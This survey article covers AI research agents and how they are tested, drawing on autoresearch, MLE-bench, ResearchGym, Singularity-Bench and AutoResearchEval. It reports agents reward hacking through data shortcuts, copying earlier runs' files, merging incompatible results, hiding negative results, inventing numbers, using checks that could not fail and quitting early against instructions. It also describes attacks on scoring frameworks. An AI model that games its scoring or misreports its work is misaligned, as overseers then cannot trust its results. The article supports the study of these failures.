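# Robustness and alignment of AI agents given open-ended research tasks

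## Research agents and how they are tested

A research agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools (a command line, files, often the web) and carries out a research task by itself. At each turn, the model reads what has happened so far, writes a command or code, and gets the output. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies the tools and memory and starts the next turn. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its commands and their outputs. Most tests of research agents use machine learning problems, where experiments are programs and need no laboratory.

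Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research themselves, and that the leading AI companies make the same assumption. An agent's work may break down partway, which is a failure of robustness. The agent may also work competently toward something other than what the user wanted, often just a higher score, which is a failure of alignment. Both are greater concerns when the task is open-ended, meaning that it leaves the method, and sometimes the goal and the standard of success, to the agent.

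### The autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published *autoresearch* (2026), a research loop small enough to describe in full. It has three main files. The first downloads the training text and measures results, and the agent is instructed not to edit it. The second contains a small language model and its training code, and is the only file the agent edits. The third is a page of plain English instructions written by the human.

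In each turn of the loop, the agent edits the training file to try an idea, such as a different learning rate or a deeper network, and trains the model for a fixed five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The measuring code then computes the loss on validation text in bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the loss fell and otherwise discards it and tries something else. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The fixed training time allows a fair comparison between large and small models, but it also means that results from different hardware are not comparable.

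*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Some critics said this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs that Google and others have run for years. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and can use the internet. The critics are right that the loop is old, but the agent's freedom to write any code is new, and it also causes the problems seen in later experiments.

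Karpathy also advises users to "disable all permissions" before they start, which presumably means turning off the prompts that make a coding agent wait for human approval. Otherwise, an overnight run would stall at the first prompt. The rule against changing the measuring code is only a written instruction, with no technical restriction to enforce it.

### What "open-ended" leaves to the agent

Open-ended autonomy combines several freedoms that a test can grant or withhold separately: choosing the question, method and data, controlling the budget, deciding when to stop, and having permissions on the machine and the web. Autoresearch grants few of these freedoms, while Kirgis and colleagues granted most of them in an experiment that gave agents six days to write a paper worthy of a top AI conference.

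| Freedom | Karpathy's autoresearch | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixed: lower the validation loss | Fixed: researchers wrote it, without hints at promising paths |
| Method | Free within one file | Free |
| Data | Fixed | Free |
| Budget | Five minutes per experiment, one GPU | Six days, $3,000 of model use and some GPU credits, for the agent to divide up |
| Stopping point | In the human's instructions | The agent's decision, up to the deadline |
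| Machine and web | Approval prompts off, internet access | Full access to a virtual machine and the open web |

In both tasks, the agent does not choose the question. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of that choice the agent had. An agent running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 built a benchmark, a set of test problems for other agents, under four levels of human direction. At the first level, the agent chose everything. At the second, it received a one-sentence statement of what to measure. At the third, it received a detailed specification with a curated list of sources, and at the fourth, it received the same specification plus advice during the work.

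A useful benchmark is hard, so lower scores here indicate a better benchmark. Claude Opus 5, which did not help build the benchmarks, scored 98 out of 100 on the one the agent invented alone. On a benchmark about whether authors' rebuttals answer their reviewers, it scored 83.1 on the version built from one sentence and 65.9 on the version built from the detailed specification. Only one run was fully autonomous. The detailed condition also added sources as well as instructions, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Still, results about "autonomous agents" are hard to interpret without knowing which freedoms the agents had.

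### Three ways to grade the work

The cheapest grader is a verifier, a program that computes the score of an agent's submission. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential test of this type from OpenAI, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU, and the verifier ranked its predictions against the human leaderboard. The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold named AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions. The scaffold mattered a great deal. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle, and in 0.8% with a general-purpose alternative. These results are now out of date. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported better results than every baseline in its comparison. RE-Bench, another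 early test, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits.

Verifiers are objective and repeatable, and each additional test takes few resources. But someone has to define success as a number before the agent starts, which rules out most questions worth a paper. The number also doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Chan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o search the agents' logs for broken rules, such as writing predictions by hand instead of training a model, and they disqualified code that was more than 60% similar to a public solution.

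Their other safeguard was held-out data, which the designers keep from the agent and use to check whether a gain is real. MLE-bench agents could ask a local server whether their submission file was valid, but the server did not return a score.

Blind peer review needs no metric, and reviewers judge each paper without knowing who or what wrote it. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

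No human edited the text or the code, but humans picked three ideas from about forty that the system had proposed, ran each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Acceptance was also easier than at a main conference, since workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions and leading conferences 20–30%. When the team inspected the code behind the successful paper, they found that roughly 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The reviewers' objections, as Yamada and colleagues summarise them, concerned the motivation for the method and the narrow range of experiments, not the overlap.

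This sort of error is hard to detect from the manuscript alone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for four failures in AI scientist systems: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked data, misused metrics, and picking the best result after the fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, report from that audit that an auditor's accuracy rose from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to 81.5% when the files from the research process were added.

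Conference review is also inconsistent. In 2014, the two organisers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, gave 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of them. The organisers later traced the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective judgments (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with about 35% if they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on which papers to choose for special presentation. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with three papers in common.

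Reviewers have disagreed at similar rates in more recent years. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated from public scores that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend even as submissions grew 24-fold. If anything, the estimate is low, since the same model gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the measured rate was 26.6% among papers that reached a decision.

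This noise makes a single acceptance weak evidence. In the 2021 experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If a developer submits five papers of that quality, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.851⁵, or about 55%. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, papers are now cheap to generate, and developers don't have to report the rejections.

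The reviewers may not be human either. ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions, according to Liu and colleagues. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites a Pangram Labs estimate that AI wrote about 21% of that year's reviews in full. Liu and colleagues also describe an adversarial study in which agents made up papers without running any experiments, and the AI review systems tested accepted up to 82% of them.

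The remaining option is to use graders who have worked on the exact question. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. They called this design shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, because nobody has published it. A grader who has spent months on the problem can also tell a real advance from plausible text, which a conference reviewer with a few hours often cannot do.

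Expert grading can be biased and is hard to scale. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Each review took days, so the study covers only two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. There is no objective answer key to settle a disagreement with a grader. An expert who reads only the finished paper can also miss how the agent produced it, so Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code.

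### Robustness and alignment

Robustness, for a research agent, is the ability to keep producing sound work across repeated runs, long durations, setbacks and changed conditions. MLE-bench recorded two simple robustness failures, neither of which benefited the agent. Chan and colleagues told the agents to keep improving their scores for the full 24 hours, but in two of the three scaffolds, GPT-4o tended to end its runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes. Other runs failed because the agent issued a command that overloaded the machine's memory or disk.

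Alignment here means pursuing what the person who set the task intended, within the limits they set, and reporting truthfully what the agent did, which is a narrower meaning than in most writing on AI. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks with shortcuts that could lead an agent away from this. In one, the agent must learn to predict a number from 50 measurements. The rows come in groups, as if each group belonged to one user, and the same users appear in the training data and the public test. The agent can therefore skip the learning, average the known answers for each user, and get an excellent public score. The advantage disappears on held-out data with new users. Submitting such a solution is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the task is scored instead of doing the task.

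A faulty result alone does not show whether an agent's robustness or its alignment failed. The overlapping data in the AI Scientist-v2 paper looks more like an ordinary mistake than a trick to raise accuracy, because the paper reported that its method did not work, so the agent had little to gain from an inflated test score. Settling such a case requires examining the agent's trajectory.

### Why open-ended tasks strain both

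Prasad and colleagues list three properties that make automated research prone to reward hacking: a large space of possible actions, a fuzzy objective and broad permissions. A large action space also makes robustness harder to achieve. In MLE-bench, the general-purpose scaffolds gave the agent more tools and therefore more ways to fail. One agent kept opening files thousands of lines long until they filled its context window. For alignment, the danger is that the agent's possible actions can include changing how its work is measured. In autoresearch, the measuring code is in the same folder as the file the agent edits. Prasad and colleagues prevented such changes by making their evaluator read-only, but protecting the evaluator doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a shortcut in the data.

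An agent can satisfy a loose objective in ways nobody wanted. Li and colleagues encountered this with their benchmark builder, which was meant to produce hard problems. They measured difficulty by how badly other agents did, but impossible problems, faulty graders and invented sources also lead to low scores. They had to add a separate review on five criteria, including correctness and feasibility, before they could trust a low score.

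Errors have time to accumulate in long tasks, and in early tests extra time did little to repair them. GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues gave it 100 hours instead of 24. Agents did well where a standard approach worked but struggled to recover from missteps. These results are from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Reading the record of an agent's work has not become easier, however, because a person can closely follow twelve experiments but hardly 700.

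An agent can often check its score as many times as it likes, which can inflate the score even if the agent has no intent to cheat. Suppose a test set has 20 yes-or-no labels set by coin flips, so that there is nothing to learn. One set of random guesses will get about ten right, but among 100 such sets, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is about 88%. An agent that keeps the best of them will then report at least 75% accuracy. A larger test set shrinks this effect without removing it, and a loop that keeps every change that lowers the loss is exposed to it by design. The remedy is to check the results on something the loop never optimised. Karpathy's trial of the 20 changes on a larger model was roughly such a check, so the 11% gain there is better evidence than the falling loss in the agent's own log.

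## Reliability across repeated runs

An agent that solves a research task once may fail at it the next time, so a single success shows that it can do the task but not that it usually will. Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions soon diverge. An early choice, such as which method to try first, can determine the rest of the run.

Researchers use two measures to tell these apart. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, then:

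- the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- the chance of success in all k runs is p^k

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent run, it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs and about a 0.24% chance of succeeding in all five. A developer could truthfully quote either number for the same agent.

The 83% is only useful if someone can tell which of the five runs succeeded. A user with a good verifier can start five runs and keep the best, but otherwise has to trust whichever run they got. The first formula also applies to misconduct. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its runs has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in a hundred runs.

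Both formulas are inaccurate if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so for k = 5 the formulas predict 97% and 3%, but the true value of both measures is 50%. The same effect appears in the results of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%, but the measured value was 47%. Kimi K3 was less consistent. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% in all 20 attempts.

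*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) usefully sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. Retrying helps only with the second group. On one class of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts, and the same failures recurred on each attempt. Coding agents solve many tasks only some of the time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores fall two- to threefold when all three attempts at a task must succeed rather than at least one.

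### ResearchGym: one success in fifteen

Research tasks take hours of computing, so few studies run each one 20 times. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave the agent three attempts at each of five tasks. The tasks come from papers that earned special recognition at leading AI conferences in 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. For each paper, the agent received the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the code for older methods (the baselines), but not the paper's own method. It had to invent a method that beat the best baseline. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which mostly test the same method on different data, and each task has one primary sub-task.

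The main agent was GPT-5 in a general-purpose scaffold, and each run had 12 hours, $10 of model use and one GPU. The agent beat the baseline on the primary sub-task in 1 of 15 runs. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, where completing a sub-task only required producing a valid result.

The one successful run was on a method for explaining which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. It also surpassed the solution in the original paper, a spotlight at the ICML conference, but on only one of the task's two versions of its metric. On that version, the agent scored 0.589 against the paper's 0.463. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the paper (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Averaged over the two, the agent was about 7% ahead of the paper. It used a different idea from the paper's, and Garikaparthi and colleagues credit the result to unusually disciplined work, in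 which the agent tracked its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors.

Results on other tasks varied similarly between runs but were less successful. In continual learning, where a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the best of three runs reached 80% accuracy and the mean was 31%, both below the baseline of 87%.

Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the agent's success rate precisely. For one success in 15 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.2% to 32%. The uncertainty about research in general is even greater, because three runs on the same task are not independent evidence about it. Three failures also don't show that the agent cannot do a task, since an agent with an even chance of success will fail three times in a row one time in eight. GPT-5 is also an old model by now. The results do support the conclusion that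 this agent usually failed to beat a good baseline on problems like these.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then tried to find out why the agent failed so often. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help, and progress typically stopped after about nine hours anyway. When they told the agent the core idea of the withheld method, it understood the idea but still did not reach the baselines. On the reinforcement-learning task, its plan followed the hint, but the component meant to generate extra training data produced none, and the agent scored 71, compared with 4,101 in the paper. This suggests that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than coming up with one, although there were only a handful of these runs.

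The team also used a second AI agent to search the logs and file changes for signs of cheating, such as edited grading code. During the set-up period, Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had copied files from earlier runs. In another case, it combined the best numbers from two incompatible versions of its method. The team isolated the workspaces before the final runs and threw out the combined result.

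### Singularity-Bench: a stronger agent, one run per task

By November 2026, the best agents performed far better than this. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on six AI development tasks: three stages of training a model, serving a large model to users, building a coding scaffold and managing a GPU cluster. The agents had 4 to 12 hours per task, a minimal codebase and no internet access. Their results were compared with those of mature systems built by people, such as Claude Code for the scaffold task, running on the same hardware.

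The Singularity-Index averages an agent's scores on six tasks. Each score is divided by the human system's score, with the ratio inverted where lower is better, and a failed submission counts as zero. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 1.25. It beat the human system on five tasks and statistically tied with it on the sixth, which was to train a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and the highest of them was GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, at 0.97. Of the 66 submissions, 8 failed, including 6 of the 11 server submissions.

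More than half of Opus 5.5's lead comes from one task, the middle stage of training, where it scored 1.8 times as high as the human recipe. Without that task, its index would be about 1.14. Its win on the coding scaffold (0.468 against 0.438) depends on one additional bug fix, worth 0.067.

Each agent had only one scored run per task, so the benchmark measures neither pass@k nor pass^k. The closest thing to repeated runs is a set of reruns of the serving task at lower reasoning settings. That task is scored by simulated income per GPU-hour, and the human-built server earned $8.18.

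| Reasoning effort | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below the human system | Below |
| Medium | Above ($11.07) | Below |
| High | Below ($7.31) | Below |
| Extra high | Above | Below |
| Maximum (the scored run) | Above ($11.52) | Above ($9.70) |

Opus 5.5 won at medium effort but lost at high effort, which would be unexpected if effort explained the results. Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences to design choices and to how long each run kept working. Both can vary from run to run, so another attempt at maximum effort might well have produced a different result. Opus 5.5 can match or beat strong human systems across all six jobs, but how often it would do so is unknown.

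Cheating is a less likely explanation for the high scores, because the team looked for it thoroughly. They had AI models devise attacks on the scoring and another model carry them out, and many succeeded against Harbor, a widely used evaluation framework. The team then added safeguards, including a log that the agent cannot alter and a forced stop of all its processes before grading, and these caught every attack in the study, though attacks that nobody thought of could still get through. An AI judge also reviewed the submissions and failed one by GLM 5.3 that manual review found to contain an unintentional bug.

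### Two long projects

Benchmarks record whether a run failed, but longer case studies are better at showing how it failed. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent spend ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. It ran about a hundred experiments, one at a time, on a shared computing cluster. As in Karpathy's autoresearch, it kept each change that improved the result and reverted the others. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, with about 80% of the gain coming from the first change.

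The early faults were mundane. The agent would submit a training job and end its turn without waiting for the result. It also mistook queued jobs for running ones and interpreted results that did not exist. Twice it tried to train on the cluster's login machine, which all users share.

Later, whenever a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small, safe changes for several experiments, even though its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It did not become bolder again until a person intervened. In the final phase, the agent repeatedly called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation on the current design.

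Safdar and Saadeldin blame the workflow for most of this. A rule that keeps only immediate improvements makes the search greedy, so any agent that follows it will look cautious. When they gave the same agent access to the literature and encouraged it to change code, the share of its proposals that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%. But they changed the tools and the instructions together, so it is unclear which mattered. The rule is a weaker explanation for the agent's caution after failures, because the agent was allowed to try something else. All of this evidence comes from a single run on one problem.

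Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026), in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, ran eight shorter campaigns at Nokia Bell Labs. The task was to find the document that resolves a reported fault in a telecom network. The main metric, Recall@1, is the share of fault reports for which the top result is correct. The best campaign, a single agent running Cursor's Composer 2.5, reached 0.343 after 17 experiments. That beat an earlier human-designed system that combined several models (0.251), but not the company's best (0.380).

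Min and colleagues varied the model, the number of agents and whether the documentation described the techniques behind the company's best system. They report results for eight of the twelve possible combinations, with one campaign each. Two of the campaigns used the same single Cursor agent and differed only in the documentation. The informed agent scored 0.343 and the uninformed one 0.274, but the informed agent never used the extra information, so the gap may be mostly chance. It is about as large as most of the other differences in the study. The comparison between ten weeks of agent work and ten months of human work is also loose, because the agents started from data, code and baselines that people had prepared.

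These agents had operational faults of their own. They stalled, and Cursor's agent often repeated earlier experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes debugged the environment instead of doing research. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B was supposed to start a team of agents, it frequently explained how to start one instead.

### What scaffolds and instructions repaired

| Fault | Attempted remedy | Outcome |
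|---|---|---|
| Ending a turn as if a submitted job were done (Safdar and Saadeldin) | A script that wakes the agent when the job ends | Worked |
| Mistaking queued jobs for running ones (same study) | A status tool with only three answers: queued, running, finished | Worked |
| Training on the login machine (same study) | A script that blocks such commands | Worked, after a written ban had failed |
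| Stalling or stopping early (Min and colleagues) | An instruction to "never stop", then an outer script that restarts the agent | The instruction failed, the script worked |
| Leaving GPU capacity unused (same study) | An instruction to maximise use | Remained |
| Ignoring known good techniques (same study) | A description in the documentation | Remained |
| Waiting on a crashed job (Garikaparthi and colleagues) | Prompts, and a tool for checking on jobs | Remained |

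Most of the remedies that worked use ordinary code to take a decision away from the agent. This is possible when the right behaviour is a simple rule, such as never training on the login machine, but much harder when the agent has to judge whether an experiment is worthwhile or whether something has gone wrong. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code noticed that a training log had not changed for about eight hours. It decided that the output was probably delayed and kept waiting, but the training had crashed. In another run, a tool for running jobs in parallel made such problems worse. The GPT-5 agent took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes.

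A scaffold can also cause failures. In Singularity-Bench, MiniMax M3 wrote one malformed command 53 minutes into a 12-hour training task. Codex treated it as the end of the session, which stopped the training before the model had saved anything. MiniMax M3's index was 0.61 in Claude Code and 0.22 in Codex, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's was 0.49 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex. Each task was run only once, so some of these gaps could be luck, but no scaffold appears to be best for every model.

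Stronger models also show these simple faults. Opus 5.5 was instructed to use the full 12 hours for its serving run, but it stopped early at all four lower effort settings, in one case after 3.8 hours. GPT-6.1 Sol misread the elapsed time in one run and stopped after 7.5 hours. An outer script like the one in the telecom study might have kept both models working. Even with such repairs, the architecture search needed a person to spend one to two hours a day during active phases watching for faults and getting the agent unstuck.

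## Judgment and self-checking when no score guides the work

In a loop like Karpathy's, a program computes the loss after every experiment, so the agent can tell whether its last change helped. Most research has no such program. The researcher has to choose a question worth answering, decide what evidence would answer it, abandon approaches that aren't working, and recognise when the work is good enough to report. These decisions make up research judgment, which some researchers call taste. An agent can program well and still make these decisions badly, and recent tests seem to give conflicting results on how often that happens.

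### Two rejected papers

In their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues left all of these decisions to the agent except the choice of question. Both questions came from NeurIPS submissions. One was whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable habits of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers for that data.

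Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. An author of the persona paper gave the agent's version 2 out of 6, a reject, and an author of the TabPFN paper gave 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agents scored poorly despite capable engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU machines and wrote complete papers. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

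Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five failures: poor judgment about what is publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, not abandoning dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions.

The persona agent had planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but after five hours it had tried only one, seen some positive results and committed to it. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests with mostly artificial changes to the data. It spent its remaining time, more than four days, on a paper arguing that the model's internal signals were no use for such an alarm. The grader called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents relied on small, weak tests to answer large questions, so the persona agent committed to a method too early and the TabPFN agent gave up too early.

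The agents could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. In fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, such as that the traits were hand-picked. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents seem to have given them similar weight. One outside review tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

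This might mean that agents are better at criticising research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 model budget, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to use it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review for that alone.

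To find out whether OpenClaw was the cause, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. An outer script restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new review each time. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test its best candidate properly. It found a real dataset of the right type, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes, but neither agent's paper made a new contribution.

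### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two rejections are a small sample, but the logs are stronger evidence because the same habits appear in both main runs, the pilots and the Codex run.

The graders were not blind, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for this to matter, and they published the reviews so that other experts can judge. The AI reviewers provide a partial check because they saw only the PDF. They were milder than the human graders and mostly returned a "weak reject", but they did not accept the papers either.

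Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge another possible source of bias, since they helped lead the study and are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. For future rounds, they would like people who disagree with them on the core team. Before the runs in this round, they surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance of an acceptable paper. Most also expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors they could not fix, which did not happen.

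A reader of that essay objected that budgeting, calling in reviewers and deciding when to stop depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The Codex run is only partial evidence against this, because it covered one question and has no reported author's score. The task may also have contributed to the failures. It required a paper and gave the agent no way to report finding nothing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim.

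The choice of models is now the most obvious limitation. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

### AutoResearchEval: 800 runs and 45 ways to fail

Two papers are enough to show how an agent fails but too few to show how often, so Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 trajectories for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Their test, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks drawn from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task gives the agent what scientists knew before the paper and the question that remained open, but not the paper's method or result. In 70 open-ended tasks, the agent gets no feedback on its progress. The other 30 have a target, such as the best human result.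 Eight combinations of model and scaffold ran each task once. An AI judge, which the team had checked against human labels, then searched the code, logs and data of every run as well as the report.

Human experts had first read complete trajectories and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. Each pattern has a place on two axes. One is the stage of research where the failure appears: planning, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing or self-review, with an extra group for failures that span several stages. The other is the underlying cause, for which there are four categories:

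- grounding: claims that the evidence does not support
- depth: shallow thinking and failure to change course
- integrity: shortcuts and concealment
- engineering: crashes, broken commands and numerical errors

With two axes, failures from different stages can share a cause. For example, an agent that considers only one hypothesis during planning and an agent that barely reviews its own report both fail because their work lacks depth.

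| Pattern | Stage | Cause | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a critical flaw in its own work but reports the conclusion anyway | Self-review | Depth | 82.5% |
| Overclaims and hides negative results | Writing | Integrity | 78.1% |
| Draws a conclusion that the method does not support | Analysis | Grounding | 77.5% |
| Runs code that differs from the method it describes | Execution | Grounding | 72.1% |
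| Validates a result with a test that could not have failed | Execution | Integrity | 69.0% |

The judge found 12,712 failures, about 16 per run, and only 7.9% of them were engineering faults. The agents also handled the engineering well in the shadow evaluations.

An agent can find a flaw in its own work and leave it uncorrected. In one run, an agent forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had hardly learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent wrote that this baseline was almost certainly broken and "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have been a small job, but the agent didn't do it and kept the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

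Another agent worked hard on the wrong part of its task. It had to recover unknown quantities in six physics problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference solution. Five of the six results were between −2.4 and +0.9, and the sixth was −12.1. The agent correctly identified the sixth as the main weakness, made one attempt to improve it, and decided that there was too little data to do better. It then raised a result that already beat the reference from 0.38 to 0.79. Improving the sixth result by about 3.5% would have raised the average just as much. The agent may have been right that the data was limited, but its earlier attempts had raised the sixth result from −56.5 to −12.1, so it had reason to try again.

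A third agent had to learn to solve a family of equations from examples. The accompanying notes gave the exact solution for one equation, so the agent submitted that formula and never opened the training data. The formula's error was close to zero. This was competent work, but the purpose of the task was to learn from data, and the agent had not done that.

### The claim of a single cause

Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to a single deficit, the lack of a "metacognitive loop" in current agents. In this loop, a researcher checks the output against the evidence, revises it when the two disagree, and asks whether the method was sound. Their main evidence is that the same failure patterns recur in all eight combinations. Four patterns are among the ten most common for every model, and the ignored self-review is for seven of the eight.

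The data supports a weaker claim. Any error in a final report is one the agent failed to catch and correct, so saying that agents lack a loop of checking and correcting nearly restates the result. The failures also have different causes and would need different remedies. When a report contradicts the logs, the agent never compared the two, and a program could make it do so. The agent with the broken neural network made the right comparison but did not act on it. In that case, the system could refuse the report until the agent changes the result or the claim, as Fei and colleagues suggest. But no such rule can help an agent that never thought of a second hypothesis, because the run contains nothing to compare.

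Fei and colleagues also attribute the deficit to the models rather than the scaffolds, but their design cannot establish this. Six models ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. Every agent went through the same six stages, ending with a self-review, and no rule required it to change the report after a bad review. This procedure could explain the agents' shared failures just as well as a weakness common to the models could. The team says it did not test whether a better scaffold would help, and it treats its labels for lack of depth as less certain than the others. Human researchers overclaim too, but all 800 trajectories come from agents, so there is no human rate for comparison.

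The shadow evaluations are a rough test of the idea, because their agents did have a loop of checking and revising. The agents received repeated reviews, which the outer script enforced in the Codex run, yet their papers did not become good. Such a loop is probably necessary for good research, but it was not enough for these agents, which identified many of their papers' faults but could not come up with a better study after a bad review.

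### Reports that claim more than the run produced

Agent-written papers overclaim in at least two ways: they make unsupported claims and they invent results. In Fei and colleagues' data, unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems, but the strongest systems invented results much less often. The judge found made-up numbers or tables in 3 of 100 runs for Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

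An agent can overclaim without intending to deceive anyone if it simplifies the work when something goes wrong and then reports what it had planned to do. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) documents this kind of simplification in four research projects at the AI lab Lossfunk. In one, the agent was supposed to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a method that plans by searching ahead. Training ran into time limits after 1% of its steps, so the agent rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method without the search, and the program no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. The six recurring failures they list also include "overexcitement", in which the agent declares success despite obvious failure.

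Three of the four projects failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and took 48 of 254 submissions. The team rated the writing as at least 95% the work of AI, but people had edited the draft with Claude Code, including one round specifically "to temper overoptimistic claims about results". The team describes the first drafts as technically accurate, so the fault was probably more in the emphasis than in the numbers. Even so, the acceptance is weak evidence of what the agent would have claimed on its own. The models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, are also old by now.

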